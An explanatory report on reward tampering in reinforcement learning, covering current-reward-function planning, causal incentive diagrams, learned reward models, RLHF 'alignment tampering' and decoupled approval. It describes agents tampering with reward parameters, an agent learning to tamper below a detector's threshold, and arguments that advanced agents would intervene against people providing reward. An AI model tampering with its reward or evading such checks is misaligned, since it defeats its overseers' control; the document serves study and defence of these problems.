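# Whether guarantees against reward tampering survive when the agent's reward function is only approximated

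## How scoring plans with the current reward function removes the motive to tamper

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, with numerical rewards. Designers write or train a rule that assigns a number to every situation the agent can bring about, and a learning procedure moves the agent towards behaviour that collects a high total. Such agents have found strategies in Go and StarCraft that surprised expert players. But the rule has to be carried out by something in the world, such as a program on a computer or a person with a button. An agent able to change that program or influence that person could raise its total without doing the task, which AI safety researchers call reward tampering.

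One proposed remedy leaves the reward function open to tampering but changes how the agent scores its plans. The agent judges each plan by the reward function in force when it plans, even for steps that come after the function has changed, so changing the function doesn't in itself raise a plan's score. The proof of this assumes that the agent can look up the exact reward of any state it imagines. Outside small test worlds, designers rarely have such a look-up and instead train a model to estimate rewards, with some error. How much of the guarantee survives depends on what the proof uses, so this section explains the exact version first.

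### Reward functions that the agent can change

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the world is in a state Sₜ and the agent picks an action Aₜ. The probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ depends only on the current state s and the action a. A reward function R gives each state s a number R(s). A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An episode is a run of m steps, and the return is the sum of its rewards. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

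Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, add one thing to this setting: the reward function has parameters, and the agent's actions can change them. Their running example is a small grid on which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. At any step the reward is

a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

At the start, a is +1 and b is −1, which rewards the agent for diamonds in the goal area and penalizes it for rocks, as the user wants. But each parameter sits on a tile of the grid and flips its sign whenever the agent stands on that tile. The agent that collects the most reward steps on b's tile once, making b +1, and then pushes everything it can into the goal area.

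The parameters at time t are θₜ, and R(s; θₜ) is the reward they give to state s. The complete description of the world consists of θₜ and the proper state, which contains the positions of the agent, the rocks and the diamonds.

The intended reward function is the one that would encourage the task the designers want done. The implemented reward function is the physical or computational object that issues rewards at a given time, here the formula with whatever values a and b have at that time. Gaming and tampering are two ways an agent can benefit from a gap between these functions. In gaming, the agent exploits a flaw that the implemented function had from the start, without altering anything. For example, the designers of the video game CoastRunners wanted a boat to win a race, but an agent found that it scored more by circling and repeatedly hitting the same targets while crashing into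 other boats. In tampering, the agent influences the reward process in a way that breaks the conditions under which it was meant to work. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug through which the right sequence of moves inside the game executes arbitrary code, and a capable player could use it to rewrite the score.

The guarantee covers only changes to the reward function. Tampering with the function's inputs, such as gluing a picture in front of a camera so that the function counts the task as finished, requires other remedies. The guarantee also does not prevent gaming, since an agent that faithfully pursues a flawed reward function will exploit its flaws.

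Everitt and Hutter want an agent that would leave its reward function alone even if it could change it. They do not expect defences such as isolating or encrypting the reward program to keep pace with more capable agents, because a sufficiently capable agent may find its way around most of them. To design an agent that doesn't need such defences, they need a precise account of when an agent has a reason to change something.

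### Reading goals off a causal diagram

That account uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of the causes and effects in a decision problem. Chance nodes represent events, decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes represent the quantities whose sum the agent maximises. Arrows connect the nodes without forming a loop. An arrow into a chance or utility node marks a possible causal influence, while an arrow into a decision node marks something the agent knows when it chooses.

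An instrumental goal, in ordinary words, is an effect that the agent can cause and that in turn raises its utility. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, gave this a formal definition under the name "instrumental control incentive". Take a decision, a variable X and the total utility U. Let the agent follow an optimal policy, but let X alone take the value it would have had under some other choice d. There is an instrumental goal on X if, for every optimal policy,

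E[U, with X as choice d would have made it | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

The test is whether, if the agent could choose its effect on X independently of all its other effects, that choice would change its expected utility.

Under the graphical rule, a diagram admits an instrumental goal on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node. This is because the decision can affect only nodes downstream of it, and X can affect a utility only if it is upstream of that utility. The theorem behind this rule covers only a single decision. To apply it to a whole episode, one can treat the choice of a policy as the decision, or fix the rules that determine later decisions and treat those decisions as events.

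The rule can be applied to a content recommender whose utility is the number of clicks it gets. The system chooses posts, the posts influence the user's opinions, and those opinions influence clicks. Because the influenced opinions lie on a path from decision to utility, the system may have a reason to shift them, for instance because a more emotional user clicks more predictably. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow leads from the decision to them, so they cannot be an instrumental goal. Everitt and colleagues then redesign the objective so that the system earns utility for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. No arrow leads from the influenced opinions to this new utility, so the system no longer has a reason to manipulate them, although it still could.

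The rule can prove that an instrumental goal is absent, but not that one is present. A diagram shows which variables may influence which, but not how strongly or in what way. If no path runs through X, no choice of probabilities and reward values that fits the diagram can produce an instrumental goal on X. If a path does run through X, some choice of these numbers would produce the goal, but the actual numbers may not, because the influence may be too weak to matter or two effects may cancel. For example, if the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, a path runs through its parameters but the agent gains nothing by changing them. The diagrams also do not show which of two incentives is stronger.

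The guarantees also don't cover side effects. An optimal policy may reliably change X while doing something else, but if X leads to no utility, changing it doesn't count as an instrumental goal under the definition. An agent without a goal to tamper may therefore still tamper, by accident or because the reward program happens to be in the way.

### The standard agent and the current-RF agent

Consider an episode of three steps, with states S₁ to S₃, parameters θ₁ to θ₃, actions A₁ and A₂, and the rewards as utilities. A standard reinforcement learning agent at time t looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

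R(Sₜ₊₁; θₜ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; θₘ).

A standard agent scores each future state with the reward function that will be in force at that time. In the diagram, two kinds of path lead from the first action to the later rewards. One passes through the states, as in A₁ → S₂ → R₂, and represents moving diamonds to the goal area. The other passes through the parameters, as in A₁ → θ₂ → R₂, and represents stepping on a tile. The designers want the agent to use the first kind, but the agent has no reason to distinguish between them. Claim 1 in the 2021 revision of the paper is therefore that standard agents may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the reward function. The claim is worded with "may" because it rests on the presence of a path.

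Current-RF optimization, where RF is short for reward function, changes one subscript. The agent maximises the expected value of

R(Sₜ₊₁; θₜ) + … + R(Sₘ; θₜ),

so that the parameters it has now evaluate every future state. In the diagram for the first action, the arrows into the rewards come from θ₁, and the arrows from θ₂ and θ₃ are gone. The agent would score higher if θ₁ were different, but θ₁ is settled before A₁ happens, and no path leads back to it. Its position is that of the user's original opinions in the recommender: it matters to the score and lies out of reach.

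Everitt and Hutter credit the idea of scoring plans with the current reward function to Jürgen Schmidhuber. In 2003 he proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite all of its own code, including its reward function, and had it judge simulated futures by the reward function it held at the time. Daniel Dewey (2011) argued for agents that maximise a utility function instead of an incoming reward signal, and Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring (2011) and Bill Hibbard (2012) analysed agents that can modify themselves. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*, sort this and related work by what the agent tampers with.

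A designer may consider the initial reward function the right one to pursue, but optimising it instead of the current function makes less difference than it seems. At step 50, the agent has to rely on a stored memory of the initial function, so it optimises whatever that memory contains at that point.

### Whether the agent plans for its own change of mind

A current-RF agent may undo its own earlier actions if its reward parameters change, because it picks A₁ using θ₁ but will pick A₂ using θ₂. For example, an agent that is rewarded at first for both rocks and diamonds, and later only for diamonds, will carry rocks into the goal area and then clear them out again. This is called time-inconsistency (TI), and a current-RF agent can handle it in two ways.

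A TI-considering agent takes into account how changes to its reward parameters would affect its later actions. It plans by backward induction. For the last decision, it computes which action each possible setting of the parameters would favour in each possible state. Then it moves back one step and does the same, taking the later choices as given, until it reaches the present. It scores the whole plan with its present parameters, but predicts its later actions from the parameters it expects to have when it takes them.

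A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it would go on pursuing the present function for ever. For each policy it predicts the states, adds up R(Sₖ; θₜ) over the remaining steps, and takes the first action of the policy with the highest sum. It needs no forecast of the parameters at all. (The 2019 version of the paper has "TI-aware" and "TI-unaware" for the same two agents.)

In the diagram for the TI-considering agent, one path through the later parameters remains, A₁ → θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, because θ₂ influences the agent's next action, which influences the final state. Claim 2 covers this agent, whose only reason to influence later reward functions is their effect on its own later behaviour. This is usually a reason to keep the function as it is. The TI-ignoring agent needs two diagrams, one for reality and one for the model it plans with. In reality θ₂ influences A₂, but in the agent's model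 A₂ follows θ₁. The arrow from θ₂ to A₂ therefore carries no useful information in that model, and deleting it removes the last path from θ₂ to any reward. A TI-ignoring agent thus has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function (Claim 3).

In the version with flipping tiles, the two agents behave differently when the shortest way to a diamond crosses the diamond tile. The TI-ignoring agent walks over the tile because its plan assumes that it will keep fetching diamonds afterwards. In fact, crossing the tile changes a to −1, and from the next step on the agent works to keep diamonds out. A TI-considering agent foresees this reversal and walks around the tile.

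An earlier, more general analysis would favor the second agent. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) considers an agent that can replace its utility function with any other at any step. The paper concludes that this freedom is harmless if and only if the agent evaluates the future with its current utility function and anticipates the consequences of modifying itself. It proves that under these conditions all optimal policies are essentially non-modifying, whereas Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy is. The TI-ignoring agent meets the first condition but not the second. It has no reason to tamper but also no reason to avoid tampering, which is a weaker property than the word "guarantee" suggests. Its advantage is that it also has no reason to stop a user from correcting its reward function.

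### The three assumptions

These claims depend on the absence of certain arrows in the diagram, so the influences those arrows would represent must also be absent in the world. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed journal version by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, presents the requirements as three assumptions.

- The reward function is private. It influences the proper state only through the agent's own actions, so there is no arrow from θ₂ to S₃. The assumption fails where others can read the agent's code and react to it. In open-source game theory, the study of programs that inspect one another before they deal, changing one's own reward function can be essential to getting a good contract, and then a current-RF agent has a perfectly ordinary reason to change it.
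- The reward function is uninformative. Reading θ₂ tells the agent nothing useful about how the world will go that it could not know otherwise. Suppose instead that the operators lower the reward for one corridor because they have heard that it will flood. The new parameters would then be worth reading for the weather news alone, and the arrow from θ₂ to A₂ could no longer be deleted as useless.
- Rewards are state-based. The reward that the current function gives to a future moment depends on the proper state at that moment and not on the reward function in force by then. This excludes an arrow from θ₂ to the reward that θ₁ assigns.

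The third assumption rules out the shortcut of using a reward function that penalises changes to its own parameters. The 2016 paper makes a corresponding assumption and gives a reason to do without such a penalty. Some self-modifications are useful, such as a faster program with essentially the same behaviour, and a penalty that exempts exactly those would be hard to write. For a TI-ignoring agent, Everitt and Hutter consider a penalty for walking over the parameter tiles, but they leave open whether anyone could reliably specify one in a world more complex than a grid.

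None of the three assumptions mentions the accuracy of the reward values. They concern what influences what.

### The gridworld test

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, ran the comparison on a variant of rocks and diamonds. They borrowed a mechanic from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which words on the board set the rules and the player can push those words. The board has more rocks than diamonds. The user wants diamonds, and the words initially attach the reward to diamonds.

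The standard agent soon learned to push the reward word and then collect rocks, while the current-RF agent left the word alone. The standard agent collected more reward, but the current-RF agent did much better on the diamond task.

Unlike the planning agent in the theory, the implemented agent is model-free, meaning that it learns from experience how good actions are and does not simulate futures. It trains one value function for the number of rocks in the goal area and another for the number of diamonds, and the current wording of the rule decides which one it maximises. If it bumps into the word by accident, it switches to rocks, as a TI-ignoring agent would. The agent had to learn how to get diamonds but not what the rule was, because it could read the rule correctly off the board at every step. The test confirms that the incentive works as the diagram predicts in one small world with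 ideal information, but it has no bearing on an agent that has to estimate the rule.

### What a reward query supplies

Current-RF optimization needs one extra resource, which Everitt and Hutter call query access to the reward function. This access lets the agent evaluate the reward of any state without visiting it. In a single reward query, the agent imagines a state and gets the number that the current reward function assigns to it. The revision calls the reward function "arbitrarily queryable".

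What query access requires depends on what the agent already knows. If it knows the reward function, it can calculate the reward itself. If the function has fixed but hidden parameters, they must be revealed to the agent. If the parameters can change, the agent must also know which parts of the world are parameters and which are proper state, so that it can combine an imagined S with the current θₜ. In the grid, the agent needs only the formula and the locations of the tiles that hold a and b.

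Everitt and Hutter think that in many applications an agent can score imagined states with its current reward function, since that function is usually a computer program the agent can run. They add that the imagined state must be in a form the program can read. A reward function written for camera images is of no use to an agent that predicts lists of abstract features, unless someone trains the function on those features or the agent predicts images instead.

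Exact access, spelled out, supplies four things at once, though the authors do not list them this way:

1. The number is right. It is the value of R(s; θₜ), with no error.
2. It is available for every state the agent can imagine, including states that nobody has ever seen and states in which the agent has tampered.
3. It concerns the present function, so the answer for a state after tampering is what θₜ gives to that state and not what the altered function would pay out.
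4. Getting it involves no event in the world that the agent could influence. The answer follows from θₜ, which is already fixed, and a query therefore needs no node of its own in the diagram.

Many model-based agents, meaning agents that plan with a learned simulation of the world, lack the third property because they also learn to predict the reward signal they will receive and plan to maximise it. This can be mistaken for current-RF optimization. But once such an agent has crossed a parameter tile by accident a few times, a good predictor will have learned that more reward arrives afterwards, and the agent will plan to go back. This happens more reliably as the predictor improves.

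### The switch example

A smaller example, invented for this report, shows the arithmetic. Its numbers follow from the definitions above.

An episode has 20 steps, and the environment contains one diamond, one goal area and one switch. The reward at each step is θ × (diamonds in the goal area), and θ starts at 1. Standing on the switch sets θ to 2 for the rest of the episode. It also leaves a lever visibly down, so states look different after the switch has been used, but the lever's position is not part of the reward formula.

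The direct route gets the diamond into the goal area in time for the agent to earn reward for 15 steps. The detour crosses the switch at step 2 and adds two steps, so the agent earns reward for only 13. Other plans are worse than these two.

| Plan | Steps that earn | Reward per step, as paid out | Standard agent's score | Current-RF agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 15 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
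| Detour over the switch | 13 | 2 | 26 | 13 |

The standard agent predicts a total reward of 26 for the detour and 15 for going straight to the diamond, so it takes the detour. The current-RF agent predicts the same detour, with the lever down and the rewards doubled, but it scores each predicted state using the function with θ = 1. A state at step 12 of the detour, with the diamond in place, therefore scores 1. The 13 such states add up to 13, which is less than 15, so the agent goes straight to the diamond.

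If the switch multiplies the reward by g, the standard agent tampers whenever 13g exceeds 15, so a multiplier of 1.16 is enough. The current-RF agent's comparison does not include g, so it would not take the same two steps even for a multiplier of a million.

It makes no difference here whether the agent considers its own time-inconsistency. Doubling all rewards doesn't change the order of the plans, so the agent would still follow its original plan after the switch. If the switch instead set θ to −1, the two variants would score the detour differently. The TI-ignoring agent would still score it at 13, because it assumes it will deliver the diamond. The TI-considering agent would score it at 0, because it foresees that it will keep the diamond out. Both scores are below 15, so both agents would still take the direct route.

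The loss from tampering is the exact return of the best plan without tampering minus the exact return of the best plan with it, both scored by the current reward function. With the original switch, the loss is 15 − 13 = 2. The path rule does not determine its size or sign. If the route over the switch were quicker and let the diamond earn for 16 steps, the loss would be −1, and a current-RF agent would cross the switch to gain the extra step. The doubling would still occur, but the agent's score ignores it. The diagram rules out the doubling as a reason to cross. In the original layout, the agent stays off the switch because the detour would lose it two steps of diamond reward.

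## Why the proof does not depend on accuracy, and how a learned model can break its premises

A reward model, the learned function that replaces exact look-ups, will be wrong about some states. These errors, however large, don't invalidate the proof that a current-RF agent has no instrumental goal to tamper, because the proof depends only on which variables enter the agent's score. But a learned model can also make the score depend on variables that the exact function excluded, and then the proof no longer applies.

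### What the proof uses

Everitt and colleagues use a structural causal model to make precise how the test for an instrumental control incentive isolates one effect of a decision. All randomness in such a model comes from background variables, written together as ε. Every other variable is a fixed function of its parents in the diagram and its own background variable, so once the agent has a policy, ε determines everything that happens.

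Let D be the decision, X some variable and U the total utility. X(d) is the value X would have if the agent chose d, and U[X = x] is the utility if something forced X to the value x. The nested counterfactual U[X = X(d)] is then the utility when the agent follows its policy but X alone takes the value it would have had under d. The incentive is present if, under every optimal policy, some d makes the expected value of U[X = X(d)] differ from that of U, given what the agent has observed.

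In the switch example, let X be the reward parameter θ after step 2. The standard agent's best plan is the detour, worth 26. If θ alone took the value it has on the direct route, the agent would still earn reward from the diamond for 13 steps, but at 1 per step, for a total of 13. The totals differ, so the standard agent has the incentive. The current-RF agent's best plan is the direct route, worth 15. If θ alone became 2, as on the detour, the score would still be 15, because the agent scores every state with the θ it started with.

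To prove the path rule, suppose no directed path leads from D through X to a utility. Then either no path leads from D to X, or no path leads from X to any utility. In the first case, X(d) = X for every d, so setting X to X(d) leaves U unchanged. In the second, U[X = x] = U for every x. Either way, U[X = X(d)] = U for every setting of ε, so the expectations are equal and there is no incentive.

This argument does not use the size of a reward or how the utility depends on its inputs. It holds for every model compatible with the graph, meaning every choice of functions and probabilities that respects the arrows. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proves its version of the lemma for an arbitrary policy, so the equality also holds for an agent whose planner misses the best plan.

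The theorem applies only to a single decision, which suits a TI-ignoring agent because its plan is one choice of policy. For a TI-considering agent, changes to the reward parameters can still have effects through the agent's later choices, whether the reward function is exact or learned.

### Any fixed function of the state will do

Now replace the exact function R(s; θ₁) with a reward model R̂(s) that designers trained in advance and then froze. Its only input is the proper state, so the arrows into the utilities are the same as before, and R̂ is simply another function compatible with the graph. A TI-ignoring agent that plans with R̂ therefore has no instrumental goal to influence later reward parameters, no matter how far R̂ is from the truth. (This corollary and all the calculations on the switch example below are derivations added here, not results from the papers.)

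If R̂ gives a delivered diamond 0.4 instead of 1, the direct route scores 6 and the detour 5.2. If R̂ gives it −3, the agent leaves the diamond outside. In both cases the doubling adds nothing to any plan's score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the same separation for current-RF designs that learn both their simulation and their reward function, where what the agent tries inside the simulation cannot directly alter the reward model outside it.

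The corollary guarantees little about behaviour. An agent with a bad model may do the task badly, and it may cross the switch for some reason other than θ. The loss this can cause depends on the size of the model's errors, which the proof does not use.

The corollary also assumes that R̂ does not take the reward parameters as input, that it represents the reward function in force at planning time, and that its outputs do not depend on data the agent can still influence. An exact look-up of R(s; θ₁) meets these conditions by construction, but a trained model meets them only if its designers ensure that it does.

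### When the model takes the switch as input

Designers often train a network on everything their sensors record. If the record includes the reward parameters, the network can make its estimate depend on them, which adds an arrow from θ₂ to the reward and breaks the assumption that rewards are state-based. Suppose the model in the switch example is right about diamonds but also adds a small amount w for every step at which the switch has been flipped:

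R̂ = (diamonds in the goal area) + w × (1 if the switch is flipped, otherwise 0).

The detour crosses the switch at step 2, so the flipped switch adds w on 19 of the 20 steps. The detour now scores 13 + 19w, and the direct route still scores 15. Tampering scores higher once the error w exceeds 2/19 (about 0.105), or roughly a tenth of the diamond's reward.

In longer episodes, an even smaller spurious bonus is enough to make the agent take the detour, because the detour always loses two steps of diamond reward while the bonus accumulates at every step. The threshold falls to about 0.01 with 200 steps and about 0.001 with 2,000.

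Training does not tend to make w exactly zero. If nobody flipped the switch while the data were collected, the switch input is 0 in every example, so w never affects a prediction and training has no error from which to correct it. In that case w keeps its random initial value, unless a general penalty on large weights shrinks it. If the switch was sometimes flipped, noise in the labels will usually leave w slightly positive or negative. A negative w may do no harm, because it makes the agent avoid the switch, but chance determines the sign, so the designers have no guarantee.

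The obvious repair is to remove θ from the model's inputs. This deletes the arrow by construction, so the proof applies again in full. Everitt and Hutter note that their own formalism has this restriction built in, because R takes a state and only one setting of the parameters, with no input for a later setting. Designers who copy the restriction still have to separate the reward parameters from the rest of the world, which, as Everitt and Hutter also point out, an ordinary Markov decision process doesn't do. For example, a robot's camera image of its laboratory may include the computer running the reward program.

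Even removing θ cleanly leaves the lever, which stays visibly down after the agent has used the switch. The lever belongs to the proper state, so the restricted model may still take it as input. If the model adds w whenever the lever is down, the scores are again 13 + 19w and 15, with the same threshold. Above that threshold, the agent crosses the switch to get the lever down. Strictly speaking, the theorem still holds, because the agent has no incentive to change θ and doubles the issued rewards only as a side effect, but the designers still have an agent that tampers.

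Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Their example is the recommender that earns utility for predicted clicks. If the click model has learned the effects of changed opinions, the recommender may choose the same manipulative posts as before, even though no arrow leads from the changed opinions to its utility. To avoid this, they suggest a click model that treats posts as independent of each other, or one trained on users who each saw a single post.

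Removing the lever from the inputs as well would be only a temporary fix, because another trace, such as a log entry or a worn patch of floor, can be as good a proxy. Some traces will also carry information the task needs. The recommender's remedy is more general because it works through the training data, which is meant to keep the model from ever learning what tampering would do to the signal. The direct equivalent for the switch is to use the original function to label some states in which the lever is down. A delivered diamond then gets 1 whether the lever is up or down, which pushes w towards zero during fitting. The outcome therefore depends heavily on where the labels come from.

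### When the labels are rewards issued after tampering

The easiest labels to collect are the rewards the agent received. But the function in force at each step issued that step's reward, and if the agent had already crossed the switch, the log records 2 for a delivered diamond. The best fit to such a log is

R̂ = (diamonds in the goal area) × (1 + 1 if the lever is down).

With this model, the current-RF agent scores the detour at 26 and takes it. The model is fitted correctly, but it no longer represents the current reward function.

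A less accurate model would have been safer here. Suppose the model captures only a fraction q of the doubling, so that a diamond delivered with the lever down counts as 1 + q. The detour then scores 13(1 + q), which exceeds the direct route's 15 once q passes 2/13, or about 0.154. The agent therefore stays on the direct route if the model misses nine tenths of the effect, but detours over the switch if the model is perfect. An unguarded reward model in one of the experiments described later would learn a tampering bonus in the same way.

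The contaminated labels cause harm only because the model's inputs distinguish the two situations. If the inputs include neither θ nor the lever, the same delivered diamond is labeled 1 in some examples and 2 in others. With equal numbers of each, the model predicts 1.5. The direct route then scores 22.5 and the detour 19.5, so the agent stays off the switch.

Designers might instead keep all tampered episodes out of the log. Every recorded reward then fits both the present reward function and a rule that rewards whatever number the reward program issues, so the log cannot distinguish between them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent which learns its goal from rewards can never resolve this ambiguity. Designers use rewards to signal that something about the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work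 out what. One possibility is the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can rule this out, because any reward the agent observes is one that it was sent.

The step from this ambiguity to tampering needs several further premises.

The agent must be good enough at forming hypotheses to think of both readings, and it must not start out almost certain of the intended one. In the switch example, let p be the probability the agent gives to the reading on which the issued number is the goal. The detour is worth 26p + 13(1 − p), which exceeds 15 when p is above about 0.154.

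The agent must also lose little by testing, and it must understand what a test is worth. Suppose it expects 100 episodes and can learn from the first. Crossing the switch once loses 2 if diamonds are the goal, but gains 11 in every episode if the issued number is the goal. If p is the probability the agent gives to the second reading, the trial is worthwhile when 1,100p > 2(1 − p), which holds for any p above about 0.2%. Once the agent has tried it, the 2s it receives count as evidence for the reading that favours the switch.

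Finally, the agent's available actions must include some way of intervening, and the agent must be capable enough to succeed against people who would stop it. The switch example is built so that both conditions hold. In the real world they are empirical claims about advanced agents, and much of the larger conclusion depends on them. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors state that conclusion, warning that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. A reward model can mislead a much weaker agent, because this requires only the ambiguity and a learning procedure that happens to resolve it the wrong way.

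The best-known reply is that trained agents may not pursue reward at all. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that rewards during training strengthen whatever computations led to them, and that the resulting agent need not want reward, just as a person who knows how good a drug would feel need not want the drug. The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses this objection and the related comparison to evolution, which selected people for reproduction without making reproduction their aim.

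A current-RF agent searches for plans that its reward model scores highly. If the model has learned to give high scores to issued rewards, the search will find the switch, whether or not the agent "really" wants reward. Turner's objection therefore offers little reassurance about such agents, whatever its merits for policies that rewards have shaped directly.

A more promising approach is for designers who still have the original reward program to use it, instead of the altered one, to label recorded states in which the lever is down. Those labels contradict the interpretation that the issued number is what counts. The ambiguity Cohen and colleagues describe applies to agents that must infer their goal from the reward channel, not to a frozen model with labels from outside that channel. But the designers need an uncorrupted source of labels for states in which tampering has occurred. If that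 source is a person whom the agent can influence, the problem returns.

A detector used to filter out tampered rewards can fail once an agent trains against it. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering, and it caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. When they used the detector to penalise an agent during training, the agent learned a slower technique, moving two blocks a little at a time instead of one block all at once. It tampered without crossing the detector's threshold in 46% of episodes.

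### When the agent supplies the training data

Many designers keep training the reward model while the agent acts, using judgments of the agent's own behaviour, so the agent's choices influence the data and, through the data, the model. Whether this gives the agent a motive to tamper depends on which version of the model scores its plans. The agent can't affect the weights the model has now, just as it can't affect the current θ. But if it scores later states with the weights the model will have later, its actions can affect its utility through the data. Everitt and Hutter call this kind of influence feedback tampering, and give the hypothetical case of an agent that receives wireless updates to its reward function and works out how to write its own.

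Everitt and Hutter also propose a way for an agent to plan ahead for what it will learn without gaining an incentive to bias what it learns. The agent treats the user's data purely as evidence about the intended reward function. Under assumptions parallel to the three for current-RF agents, its only instrumental goal for the data is then to make them more informative. This result depends on a correct model of how the data are generated. Designers have to specify how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible intended reward function, and the usual model, which assumes that a user acts roughly rationally, does not describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. The agent can also seek informative data against the user's will, and Everitt and Hutter mention one that forcefully interrogates its user.

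So far the worry has been an agent with a motive to influence its data. *Alignment Tampering*, by Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), shows that the influence can do harm without any motive. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of fitting language models to people's preferences. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, and annotators mark the better one. A reward model learns from these comparisons, and training then moves the language model towards answers that score well. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the reward model minimises

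−log σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ is a function that turns a difference in rewards into a probability. The loss pushes the preferred answer's reward above the other's, and contains no information about why the annotator preferred it.

In the switch example, suppose every comparison pairs a state where the diamond is delivered and the lever is down with one where the diamond is outside and the lever is up. The annotator cares only about the diamond and always picks the first. If the reward model has one weight for the diamond and one for the lever, the loss depends only on their sum, so either weight can account for the choices. Gradient descent from zero raises both equally. The lever then counts as much per step as the diamond, although 2/19 of the diamond's weight would have been enough to make the agent cross the switch.

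Hahm and colleagues built the same coincidence into a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, on prompts containing the words "can you", about half its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and did not. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair. Only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41% of the pairs, and only the other answer did in 0.12%. A survey of human annotators gave a similar split, 36% against 1.3%.

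When two answers otherwise said much the same, the judge, GPT-4.1, ranked the one without the keyword "AI" higher 79% of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher reward to the answer with "AI" in 77% of such pairs. After reinforcement learning against that reward model, the share of answers containing the keyword rose from 19% to essentially 100%. The researchers also found the effect for other planted tendencies, including sexist claims, brand promotion and statements favouring the model's own preservation, when they picked the highest-scoring of several answers.

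The experiments separate two mechanisms by which the keyword spreads. The first depends on errors in the reward model. When Hahm and colleagues used the biased comparisons to train ordinary models, in which the keyword did not go together with quality, the keyword still spread, but much less, rising from 10% to 21% of answers in one model and from 11% to 15% in another. The second mechanism needs no error in the reward model. The researchers used four independent reward models to pick the best of up to 16 answers from the tampering model. All four scored the answer without the keyword higher when content was matched, yet the share of answers with the keyword still rose, because the good answers were the ones that contained it.

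This second mechanism raises more awkward questions about what a current-RF guarantee is worth. It is the language-model counterpart of a switch that lies on the quickest route to the diamond. The scorer can be right about every pair and create no incentive for the unwanted feature, yet optimisation still reliably produces it. The amplification disappeared when the researchers made the two kinds of answer equally good.

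Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained in the coincidence, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. They also distinguish their phenomenon from reward tampering in the usual sense, because the model does not manipulate the reward function to get more reward and need not know that it is in training. Mixing only 5% of biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset produced amplification comparable to that from the original tampered set. Three reward-modelling methods designed to resist spurious features either allowed the keyword to dominate or limited it but produced much smaller gains in quality.

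### Separating the question from the action

Decoupled approval, the method of Uesato and colleagues, deals with feedback that the agent's actions corrupt. A supervisor rates single actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, and the agent picks each action only for its rating, without planning further ahead. In ordinary training, the agent receives a rating for the action it has just taken, so an action that tampers with the rating corrupts the feedback about itself. Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, requests a rating for the other, and learns only from that rating.

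The proof assumes that corruption adds some amount c to the feedback, and that c depends on the state the agent has brought about but not on the question it asks. Let k be the action in question, δ(k) the honest rating, and g(k) the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make k more likely. The expected update is

E[(δ(k) + c) g(k)] = E[δ(k) g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)].

The second term splits into a product because the agent drew the executed action, which determines c, independently of k. E[g(k)] is zero because the action probabilities always sum to one, so the term vanishes and leaves the update that honest feedback would have produced.

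In a small example, again with invented numbers, an agent works or tampers with equal probability. The supervisor rates working 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 10 to any rating that arrives at that step. If the agent is rated on what it does, it gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering. If the supervisor is instead asked about an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes, on average half of the ratings for each action receive the extra 10. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, the same 1-point difference as in the uncorrupted ratings.

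Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between physical blocks encodes the agent's feedback, and the agent can push or carry these blocks. They found the following on the task of unlocking a door to reach a large apple.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
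| The same, with a penalty from the tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, rated on the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, rated on the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement over standard training comes from approval alone, because an agent that doesn't plan ahead has no reason to create opportunities for tampering. Decoupling removes much of the remaining tampering. In the policy-gradient version, tampering falls to 6%, the same rate as when the agent has nothing to gain from it and presumably tampers by accident. The supervisor in this experiment was a network trained on the true rewards, so the results provide little evidence about how well people could rate actions they never see carried out.

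The assumption about corruption is the weak point, and the authors think it is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback only for questions about themselves. Suppose that in the small case above, tampering adds 10 to ratings of tampering and nothing to ratings of working. Questions about tampering then bring 5 on average and questions about working bring 1, so training reinforces tampering. If the agent tampered less than one time in ten, training would reinforce working instead. This fits the authors' suspicion that the method can tolerate such actions when they are rare enough.

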